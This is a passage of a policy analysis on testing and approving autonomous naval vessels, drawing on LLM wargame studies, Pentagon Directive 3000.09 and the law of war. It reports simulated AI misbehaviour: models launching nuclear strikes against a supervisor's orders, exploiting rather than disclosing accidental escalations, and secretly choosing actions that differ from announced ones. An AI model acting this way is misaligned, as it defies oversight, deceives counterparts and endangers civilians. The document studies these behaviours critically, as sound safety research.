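| Two systems meeting | Place another navy's automated vessel, or a stand-in for one, five miles away | Stop raising its readiness when nothing new has happened |

Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a failure. If the vessel holds fire with a one-minute-old report and fires with a 20-minute-old report in an otherwise identical encounter, the age of the report caused the change. If the software's output varies from run to run, testers have to repeat both versions many times. They also have to combine disturbances, because an opponent can delay the reports and falsify the vessel's position at once. With four levels of severity for each of the five disturbances, testers have 1,024 combinations to try, before any repeats.

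*AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a stress test for cooperating machines such as vehicles, offers a template for testing communication faults. It treats a fixed delay, clocks that disagree and a memory that stops updating as separate faults because each degrades performance differently. Its longest fixed delay is half a second, so a navy would have to test much longer delays to cover a fleet report that is 20 minutes old.

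Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. This should include moves that escalate an encounter as well as wrong shots. The invented encounter began to escalate when the vessel turned toward the aircraft and switched on its weapons radar. One way to catch such mistakes is to show naval officers only what the frigate's captain could have seen and ask what they would do in his place. The trials should mix false alarms with real attacks on friendly ships, just as the officers' drills mix false alarms with real attacks.

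### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the vessel completes 3,000 simulated encounters without a wrong shot. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be only about 5% (0.999 to the power of 3,000). The navy can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one wrong shot in the next 1,000 real encounters. A fleet of 20 vessels with one encounter a week each would reach 1,000 encounters within a year.

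The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of clean trials. For small rates, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Failure rate they rule out, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
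| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

If each simulated encounter lasts five minutes and runs in real time, 300,000 of them would take one simulator almost three years, or 100 simulators about ten days. Trials at sea are far slower. At ten a day, even 3,000 would take 300 days.

A single failure weakens the evidence considerably. One wrong shot in 3,000 trials is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 630. Engineers will fix the fault and rerun the trial that exposed it, but the repaired software is a new system, so its count of clean trials starts again from zero. The count also restarts after every later update, unless the navy can show that the update could not have affected the vessel's decisions.

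### Why trials must resemble real encounters

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the encounters the vessel will have at sea. Suppose that it handles ordinary encounters perfectly but fires wrongly in 1 in 50 encounters where its reports are late and its position is wrong. If such encounters make up 1% of the trials, the failure rate in testing is 1 in 5,000, and the vessel has about a 55% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it does, the navy would believe that it had ruled out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. But if such encounters make up 10% of those at sea, the real rate is 1 in 500, and the chance of at least one wrong shot in the next 1,000 encounters is 86%.

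Nobody knows the true mix of encounters in advance, and an opponent can change it by jamming more often. It is probably best to test difficult encounters far more often than they are expected to occur. In this example, 3,000 trials with late reports and a wrong position would have produced about 60 failures, however common such encounters are in practice.

Running one scenario with small variations is also a poor substitute for running many scenarios. If testers run each of 30 encounters 100 times with slightly different winds and speeds, they have 3,000 trials but may have learned about only 30 situations.

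Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, explain why this matters more for AI than for most military equipment. The Pentagon rates the readiness of new technology on a nine-step scale, and a prototype can reach the seventh step by working in an operational environment. An AI system can do that and still fail in conditions unlike those in its training data. For example, a program that recognises targets well in clear weather may fail in fog, and one field demonstration might never reveal it. Browne and Bailey argue from the general properties of AI and present no test results of their own, but they reach the same practical conclusion as the arithmetic, which is that an AI system may need thousands of simulated missions in varied conditions before anyone has good reason to trust it.

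### WARBENCH: removing and contradicting information

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a published test of language models, comes close to part of this programme. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with the names and places disguised. The model reads a description of the situation, including the forces, terrain, weather and nearby civilians, and writes a plan. A plan earns up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for assigning suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own side's troops. The researchers convert the total to a scale from 0 to 1.

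They then removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences and ran every scenario again. In a separate set of runs, they replaced the same shares of the tactical details with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. Every model faced the same changes, so none did better because it got easier ones.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the nine, scoring 0.84 with complete information. Its score fell only to 0.82 with 20% of the information missing and to 0.74 with 40% missing, but dropped to 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions did more harm, lowering the score to 0.48 when 40% of the information was contradicted, likely because the model can act on a false sentence but not on a missing one.

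The written plans suggest why the scores fell. When much of the information was missing, models tended to simplify the problem instead of asking for clarification or choosing a more cautious plan. If they had troop numbers but no details of terrain or civilians, they often just compared the troop numbers. A program on the patrol vessel would make the same mistake if it lost the aircraft's identity and altitude and judged it by speed and heading alone. When reports conflicted, the models tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the other.

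The finding about clarification is weaker than it sounds because the test gave models little reason to request it. The sample prompt requires a detailed plan, and the scoring awards no points for waiting or requesting another report. A fairer test would include "get more information" as a move that takes time, and measure whether models select it more often as their information gets worse.

Three of the nine models under test, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also did the scoring. Li and colleagues checked several models against human experts on 27 scenarios, and these three matched the experts' verdicts 85% to 93% of the time. But those verdicts concerned whether a plan broke the law, so the check gives little evidence of how well the three models score timing or the choice of targets. Li and colleagues also report no scores for human officers working with the same sentences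 missing. An officer who never learns about a target can't plan for it either, so some of the fall in the models' scores reflects the missing information and not a weakness of the models.

The results for small models may matter most for a vessel that has lost its link, because it can use only the software aboard. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 0.17 and 0.22 even with complete information, and took about half a minute per answer. The approaching aircraft covers four miles in that time. Compressing the models to save memory cut the time to between 17 and 20 seconds but lowered the scores to between 0.10 and 0.15.

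WARBENCH measures the quality of a plan, not whether it would escalate a conflict. A plan can score well because it hits every priority target, but those strikes may be the ones that widen a war. The models it tested are also no longer the newest, and no published test of this kind seems to cover GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.

### Studies that vary delay

WARBENCH removes information but does not delay it. Researchers could adapt the test by replacing some sentences with what was true 20 minutes earlier. Running this version with and without the time of each observation would show whether a model takes account of a report's age when the times are given.

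*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) uses a related method, asking models about the early stages of that year's Middle East conflict while giving them only the information available at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving many actors, and judging a foreign captain's intentions is closer to the second kind. But the study examined forecasts and explanations, not decisions about whether to use force.

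Very few studies vary delay itself. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) varied it in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. Two copies of a model played for 60 seconds and could change their choice every second. Each change took effect, and reached the other player, only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The researchers ran ten trials at each delay with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4. They told the models about the delay and gave them no goal beyond maximising their own reward.

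Cooperation fell sharply at delays of five and ten seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. It fell because a slow reply delays punishment, which makes it safer to exploit the other player. One model that had not yet been punished wrote that its opponent's silence "indicates patience", and exploited the opponent again. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that cooperation recovered because very long delays slow the chain of exploitation and revenge. The length of the game may also have contributed, since a 60-second game with a 20-second delay allows only about three exchanges.

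The game does not establish that a very slow link is safer than a moderately slow one, because it had no weapons, the delays were the same for both players, and every model had the same agreeable and anxious personality. The misreading of silence is the more useful finding. The frigate's captain could make the same mistake about a patrol vessel whose operator has not yet received his warning, and so could software on either side.

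When two automated systems meet, the timing of messages may matter as much as their content. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), allowing models to communicate reduced the prevalence of conflict to 42.5%. The remaining wars began almost at once, after an average of 0.03 peaceful rounds, so a message delayed by one round would have come too late to prevent most of them. A test of two vessels should therefore vary whether the first message arrives before or after the first move, and record the opening seconds in detail.

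### Language models in simulated crises

In the best-known early experiments on escalation, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 moves that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now long out of date, and ran each simulation ten times. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and nuclear attacks occurred in rare cases, although peaceful moves were more common than escalatory ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

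Lamparth and colleagues also had language models play the Taiwan Strait game they had run with human experts. In later accounts of the result, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that they can be more aggressive. Both agree that changes to the scenario altered what the models did.

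Kenneth Payne, a scholar at King's College London, ran 21 games in which AI models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne measured escalation with a scored ladder of 30 moves, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the moves but not the scores.

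At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung on the escalation ladder, and the program's accident rule raised its move to the maximum. No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked, and the opponent backed down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves.

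The accident rule bears most directly on incomplete information. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one and told only that model. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. In the passages Payne quotes, the models described their accidents as openings to exploit or weaknesses to worry about, and none mentioned telling the opponent that the move was a mistake. GPT-5.2 wrote that one accident "provides a 'madman' window", because its opponent might now think it unpredictable. A navy would want the mistake disclosed, since quick admissions have helped to contain real incidents such as the attack on the *Liberty*.

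Deadlines also seemed to increase escalation. The median of GPT-5.2's highest moves was 175 in games without a deadline, a level of nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with one, above the level for threatening an all-out strike. If the deadlines caused this difference, it is worrying for a patrol vessel with five minutes to decide. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also involved the survival of the regime or fear of a first strike, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A better test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

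The games also resemble acting on late information, because both sides moved at the same time and neither knew the other's current move. Payne kept that gap the same throughout, so the results can't show whether a longer one would have made the models more aggressive.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in three regions to study how violence changes as a crisis continues, and scored each strike for expected harm to civilians. The average score rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so a military's choice of model also affects how much harm its advice is likely to involve. The study compares models and regions, however, and does not show whether better information would have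 restrained the models.

These simulations have too few runs to show much about rare events. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, partly make up for that by collecting about 380,000 answers, putting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times each. Scale AI also builds planning software for the US military. In questions about a crisis, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model, but nuclear use alone was always below 2%.

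The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

### Changing prompts and settings to reduce escalation

Some simple changes seem to make models less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful starting scenario from Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and added fewer than about 50 words to the prompt.

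| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The prompts included instructions to reason privately before each move, and the assigned topic seems to have mattered. Reasoning about de-escalation helped about twice as much as reasoning about risk in general. In WARBENCH, turning on a model's ordinary reasoning mode raised decision quality by only 0.02 on average.

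Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. None of their ten runs with the de-escalation prompt contained a nuclear attack, but ten runs are only enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 26%. All the versions still escalated to some degree over the 14 days, and the best ones ended about 40% below the original. Elbaum and Panter argue that better models should be easier to control, since the one they tested was small and had little safety training. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they left out the scenarios that began with an invasion or a cyberattack.

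Lowering the temperature makes a model stick to its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is restrained. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed the most restraint and lost every game against the other models, which came to exploit its restraint. A navy would have to test a de-escalation prompt against opponents that try to exploit it. A tendency to yield under pressure may be acceptable for a patrol vessel that can leave.

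### How much the prompt and the list of moves decide

A sceptic can fairly say that these results reflect the game's design more than the model. Payne told one side in its instructions that its opportunity "may not come again", and Claude repeated the phrase when explaining why it had to press its advantage. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of those models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

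The list of moves also limits what a model can do. Jensen and colleagues offered five options in a crisis, and asking for more information was not among them. When they repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all topics, models proposed 40 alternatives. Reviewers judged that 28 of these matched the model's usual answer, eight were more restrained or cooperative, and four were more forceful. This suggests the fixed list distorts the results somewhat but does not create them. Payne's games support this, because the models had eight concessions available and never used one.

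Sensitivity to prompt wording makes the headline percentages nearly useless as forecasts. Payne's results, for example, do not show that AI advisers would use nuclear weapons in 95% of crises. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, because every model gets the same prompt and the same available moves. This sensitivity is also a hazard in a real crisis, when an officer will have to word the prompt, probably in a hurry. A military can reduce that hazard by fixing the instructions in advance, but it must then test the finished product with the prompts, documents and tools it will use, because results from the underlying model may not carry over.

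### The objection that no force lets a chatbot command

Payne accepts that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The patrol vessel may not contain a language model, since a target classifier and a set of written rules could run it. Simulations in which a language model plays a head of state therefore provide almost no evidence about how such a vessel would behave, and only the basic design of the tests can be reused.

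They are more relevant to the staff ashore. Drinkall lists American contracts for planning tools that use language models, including Thunderforge, a project that the Pentagon awarded in March 2025 to a team from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. It is meant to draft operational plans and orders and to test courses of action in automated wargames, first for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. People are supposed to oversee it, but a person choosing among three drafts will rarely consider an option outside them, and automation bias may make the first draft hard to reject. A model that tends to recommend force could therefore influence a decision even if only people have the authority to make it.

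The size of that influence is unknown because the simulations leave out the officer. An experiment could give two groups of officers the same encounter and the same 20-minute-old fleet report, but give only one group a language model's summary of the report. If the officers with the summary were less likely to notice the report's age, or more likely to recommend firing, the tool would have made the late information more dangerous, even though a person made every decision.

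## Checking a system against military policy and international law

A vessel that does well in its tests still needs an official's approval before a navy can send it to sea. In the United States, that official would start with the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The hypothetical patrol vessel has a failing link, a 20-minute-old report and a wrong position, so it matters whether each rule covers those three conditions.

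### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. An officer who sets the vessel's limits in the morning and switches it on may have exercised enough judgment, even if the link fails at noon. The requirement also does not limit how old the information behind that judgment may be.

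A weapon must also complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A vessel without a link can't obtain input, so it has to stop. This is the directive's best protection against a lost link, but it applies only when the vessel is about to exceed its limits. If the aircraft is inside the permitted area at the permitted time, the vessel may fire without contacting anyone. The rule also doesn't help if the vessel calculates its own position incorrectly.

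The directive mentions degraded communications only in its definition of a failure, in a list that also includes jamming and spoofing. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which under the same definition means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not seeking the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". The directive therefore requires designers to plan for a lost link but does not treat one as a reason to hold fire.

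The directive covers old data and position error even less directly. Designers must make AI resilient to spoofing, and senior officials must verify before a system is fielded that someone will monitor changes in "data inputs" that could cause failures. An official could reasonably read this as requiring tests with late reports and false positions, but the directive does not explicitly require them.

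Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Under an exemption that matters a great deal for the patrol vessel, a weapon needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it attacks only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, to defend an uncrewed vessel. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, lists aircraft among such targets, so the exemption seems to cover shooting at a patrol plane with people aboard. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) also points out that the matching exemption for crewed ships covers only defense against sudden or mass attacks, a condition that doesn't apply to uncrewed vessels.

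A weapon qualifies as supervised only if its design lets operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Over the slow link in the earlier time budget, a veto would arrive after the shot. The directive does not specify whether a vessel keeps its exemption in that case. An official should judge the design by the link the vessel will probably have at sea, and send the design for senior review if a veto would often arrive too late.

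### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), contained a rule about lost contact for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and communications failed, it must not start selecting targets autonomously. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence.

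| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vessels | Senior review | No senior review if they attack only equipment |
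| Waiver for urgent need | Senior officials request it together, and the legal review still applies | Any one of them may request it, and the waiver clause does not protect the legal review |

Deleting the sentence on communications probably matters less than it first appears. Senior officials could already approve a weapon that fell outside it, so it was never an absolute ban. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with any autonomous mode no longer counts as semi-autonomous, so a vessel designed to choose its own targets after losing its communications link needs a review unless another exemption applies. Scharre comments only on the changes he considers most significant, and he does not discuss this deletion.

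Still, the old sentence required designers to prevent a particular failure. The new definition depends on how they intend the weapon to work, but a vessel might start selecting targets after a link failure because nobody had considered that case. An official can close this gap by requiring a test in which someone cuts the link during an engagement.

The new limit on area is an improvement, since Scharre reads it as ruling out weapons with no time or geographic limits. The waiver is narrower than it appears in the table, because another paragraph of the 2023 text still requires a legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the revision did not radically change the policy, and called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

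### The update ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September 2026, to update the 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update had to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), adds that fielded systems should be robust, steerable and controllable. A vessel that has lost its link is hard to steer, so an update that met this standard would need a rule about lost contact.

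No revised directive seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest version an outsider can check a system against. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy had no fixed revision cycle before the yearly review was introduced. A vessel that takes several years to develop may have to meet several versions of the directive.

Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would manage the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego (2026)). In one of his six questions, which bears closely on escalation, he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American basing and overflight rights, according to his office. An adversary could cause such an incident by using false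 satellite signals to steer an armed vessel across a border.

A Senate committee's draft defense bill from June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make the requirement more durable, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. The bill would not clarify how the requirement applies to a vessel that is out of contact.

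People also have to apply the rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The survey suggests that an approving official should ask to see the monitoring plan. It does not show that anyone breached Directive 3000.09, because some of the projects were at an early stage and the principles come from a 2021 memo.

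### The new targeting doctrine and the proposed command

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, while joint targeting doctrine describes how American forces choose targets. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new version. Bloomberg reviewed it and, in a story carried by NDTV, quoted a new chapter on the future that predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

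A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes what may come later. But the change from deciding to monitoring would matter a great deal on a slow link, because a person who monitors can only veto the system's actions, and the veto may arrive too late.

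The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It suggests that AI could check reports from several platforms against each other, which would help only if the reports came from separate observations. Some targeting experts want automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which are more likely to catch a change that the military's own records have missed.

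A new headquarters may eventually take over much of this work. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets targets of a nominee by 7 January and an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

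The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems rapidly. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention preventing incidents, which is a reason to keep weapons approval separate from the command that has to field them quickly. However, the memo also calls for career fields in robotics, which could help with safety if they keep operators in their jobs long enough to become experts. Patriot crews often did not stay that long.

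### Why the definitions matter

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends largely on who selects its targets. Under the 2023 text, an operator may select a "specific target group", which can be a particular flotilla but not a type of ship. A missile sent against one flotilla is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that may attack any missile boat it finds is autonomous.

This distinction becomes less clear as information ages. Suppose an operator fires a homing missile at a 30-knot ship 40 miles away, and the missile flies at 480 knots. The ship can move 2.5 miles during the five-minute flight, so a seeker that searches within three miles of the ship's reported position should find it if that position was current at launch. If the position was already 20 minutes old, the ship could be 12.5 miles from it when the missile arrives, and the seeker may find a different ship. To count as semi-autonomous,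 such a missile must rely on procedures that maximise the chance that its seeker will detect only the selected target. This requirement in effect limits the age of the information, but it applies only to such weapons and doesn't specify a maximum age.

The directive's definitions also exclude systems that are not weapons, so it does not govern Maven, the software that helped prepare the target list that included the school at Minab. CSIS proposes treating the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system. Reviews would then cover the main route by which old data reaches weapons, but they could also cover so many programs that reviewers would have little time for each. A narrower rule for software that nominates targets seems more practical.

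Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The confusion he wants to fix also affects public assurances. Patriot in automatic mode can select and engage a target without further input from an operator, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive. The claim that the department's AI never selects targets autonomously can therefore be true only if older systems like Patriot are not counted as AI.

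### Other governments and the treaty talks

Official positions elsewhere are mostly shorter and more general than the American directive. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have formulated their policies in three different ways, so ships in the same task force may operate under different standards.

| Text | What it calls for | What this means for a vessel out of contact |
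|---|---|---|
| UK defence policy on AI (2022) | Human involvement suited to the context, through live supervision or limits set in advance | It may comply if its limits are tight enough |
| NATO's principles for AI (2021) | The ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system | It needs a way to stop itself, because nobody can send the command |
| China's paper for the treaty talks (2022) | A ban on weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations | It probably escapes the ban unless it has all five features |
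| Russia's papers for the treaty talks | Human control in whatever form each state chooses, with no new treaty | Its owner decides |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Testing, training and safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves | It needs a way to stop itself |

None of these texts sets a maximum age for information or a margin for position error. The Chinese paper comes closest to addressing a lost link, because one of the five features it lists is that a weapon is impossible to stop, and a vessel that nobody can reach is temporarily impossible to stop. But the ban would apply only to weapons with all five features, and few navies would want a weapon that is also indiscriminate and evolves unpredictably, so it would rule out very little.

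The United States initiated the Political Declaration, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. It has no legal force. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text omitted this. The declaration is useful to an approving official mainly because it gives a partner navy a basis for asking how a vessel was tested.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned internationally. Formal talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that, where necessary, states should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits resemble those in Directive 3000.09 and also depend on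 the weapon having correct position and time data.

The group's mandate was to draft elements of an agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so one member can block a text. Any new protocol would bind only the states that accept it, and each would probably need years to put it into effect. An official approving a vessel today must therefore rely on existing law.

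### The duties to verify and to cancel

Existing law is stricter about old data than most of the policies are. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States never joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis of the Minab strike, says this duty is widely regarded as binding customary law. It argues that the duty requires, at a minimum, reasonably current target data. Article 52 also ties a target's status to "the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building or ship doesn't qualify just because it was a military target when someone last checked.

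Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and resources available. Planners who have months to study a building must do much more than a crew facing an aircraft five minutes away. American practice also allows for honest mistakes if the belief behind the attack was reasonable. An official who knows that a vessel's position may be wrong by five miles, and still lets it fire up to the edge of its area, would struggle to meet that test.

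Article 57 also requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Its detailed duties mainly concern targets on land. At sea and in the air, the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement of the law by naval and legal experts, sets out similar duties to gather information and cancel attacks at sea.

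What these duties require is less clear for a vessel that cannot receive new facts. On a lenient reading, nobody has breached them, because nothing has become apparent on board and nobody ashore can stop the vessel. The law accepts this for an artillery shell, which no one can recall either. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a patrol vessel may operate for days. If a civilian ship has a 2% chance of entering the area each hour, the chance is about 0.03% during a one-minute flight and 11% during a six-hour patrol.

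A stricter reading seems more convincing. The commander knows when switching the vessel on that its link may fail, and so has to take precautions then. These could include a short time limit, sensors that can recognise when a target is no longer valid, and an instruction to stop attacking if those sensors can't get a clear view. Just Security supports this reading by noting that the duty of constant care continues throughout an attack. It also asks whether anyone reassessed the situation at Minab after the first missile hit, and says that pre-programming the later missiles without such a check would be a separate legal concern.

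These duties are hard to enforce through criminal charges. A war crime generally requires intent, so Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge for errors like those at Minab. Dereliction can cover negligence, but prosecutors would still have to connect the failure to a particular person. That will be hard if a programmer, a navigator and an approving official each contributed to the error.

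### Rules about harm leave most escalation uncovered

An official could apply all these rules correctly and still approve a vessel that starts a crisis. Directive 3000.09 aims to prevent unintended engagements, in which force hits people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and its review criteria do not mention escalation. The patrol vessel's first serious mistake was to switch on its weapons radar, which is not a use of force. And if its commander meant it to shoot at unidentified aircraft, shooting down the patrol plane could count as an intended engagement, regardless of how the other government reacted.

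The law of armed conflict has a similar gap, because it limits harm to civilians and has little to do with how far a war spreads. Once two states are at war, an enemy frigate is a lawful target, even if sinking it would bring in an ally or prompt a nuclear threat. In peacetime, the UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. In 2003, in a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence. One mistaken shot might therefore give the other side a legal argument for shooting back. The Charter helps a government decide whether it may respond, but designers cannot use it to work out which movements or signals will alarm a foreign captain.

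The rules of engagement, which Directive 3000.09 requires operators to follow, cannot control escalation on their own. Commanders write them after engineers have decided how the vessel turns, when it uses its radar and what it broadcasts. If the software always treats radar as a harmless warning, an order not to provoke the frigate will not change what the vessel does. Commanders do use the rules to impose political limits, such as keeping ships away from a disputed island, and they can adjust them to each crisis much faster than anyone can amend a directive.

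The approving official should therefore add escalation to the review before the design is final. The official could require results from the test in which naval officers see only what the frigate's captain would see, including trials with the link cut and the position wrong. If many of those officers expect an attack, the vessel should not go to sea with that behaviour, even if it has never fired by mistake and lawyers have approved every weapon aboard.

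## Agreeing signals with the other side and containing mistakes

The captain of the foreign frigate sees that the patrol vessel is armed and has nobody on deck. He doesn't have access to its tests, weapon locks or legal review, so he has to guess what its movements mean. Two navies can reduce this guesswork by agreeing in advance what certain movements and signals mean. Such an agreement is a confidence-building measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* distinguishes these measures from arms control because they rely on openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons.

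No instrument can show what a program will do next. This makes software harder to verify than the missiles covered by a 1987 nuclear treaty, whose inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar-looking permitted one by measuring its neutrons. Rules about behaviour avoid this problem because anyone nearby can see whether a vessel keeps its distance, and CNAS counts this as a main benefit of such rules.

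### What two navies can agree before they meet

| Measure | How it could help in the invented encounter | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | The vessel turns away before the captain feels threatened | A distance that suits ships is too short for aircraft |
| Signal for "uncrewed, out of contact, leaving" | The captain can tell a retreat from an attack | An attacker could send it falsely |
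| Ban on aiming weapons radar | The vessel never gives its alarming warning | The two sides may disagree about which radar was on |
| Notice of patrols and exercises | The captain expects an uncrewed vessel | The vessel has drifted away from the area in the notice |
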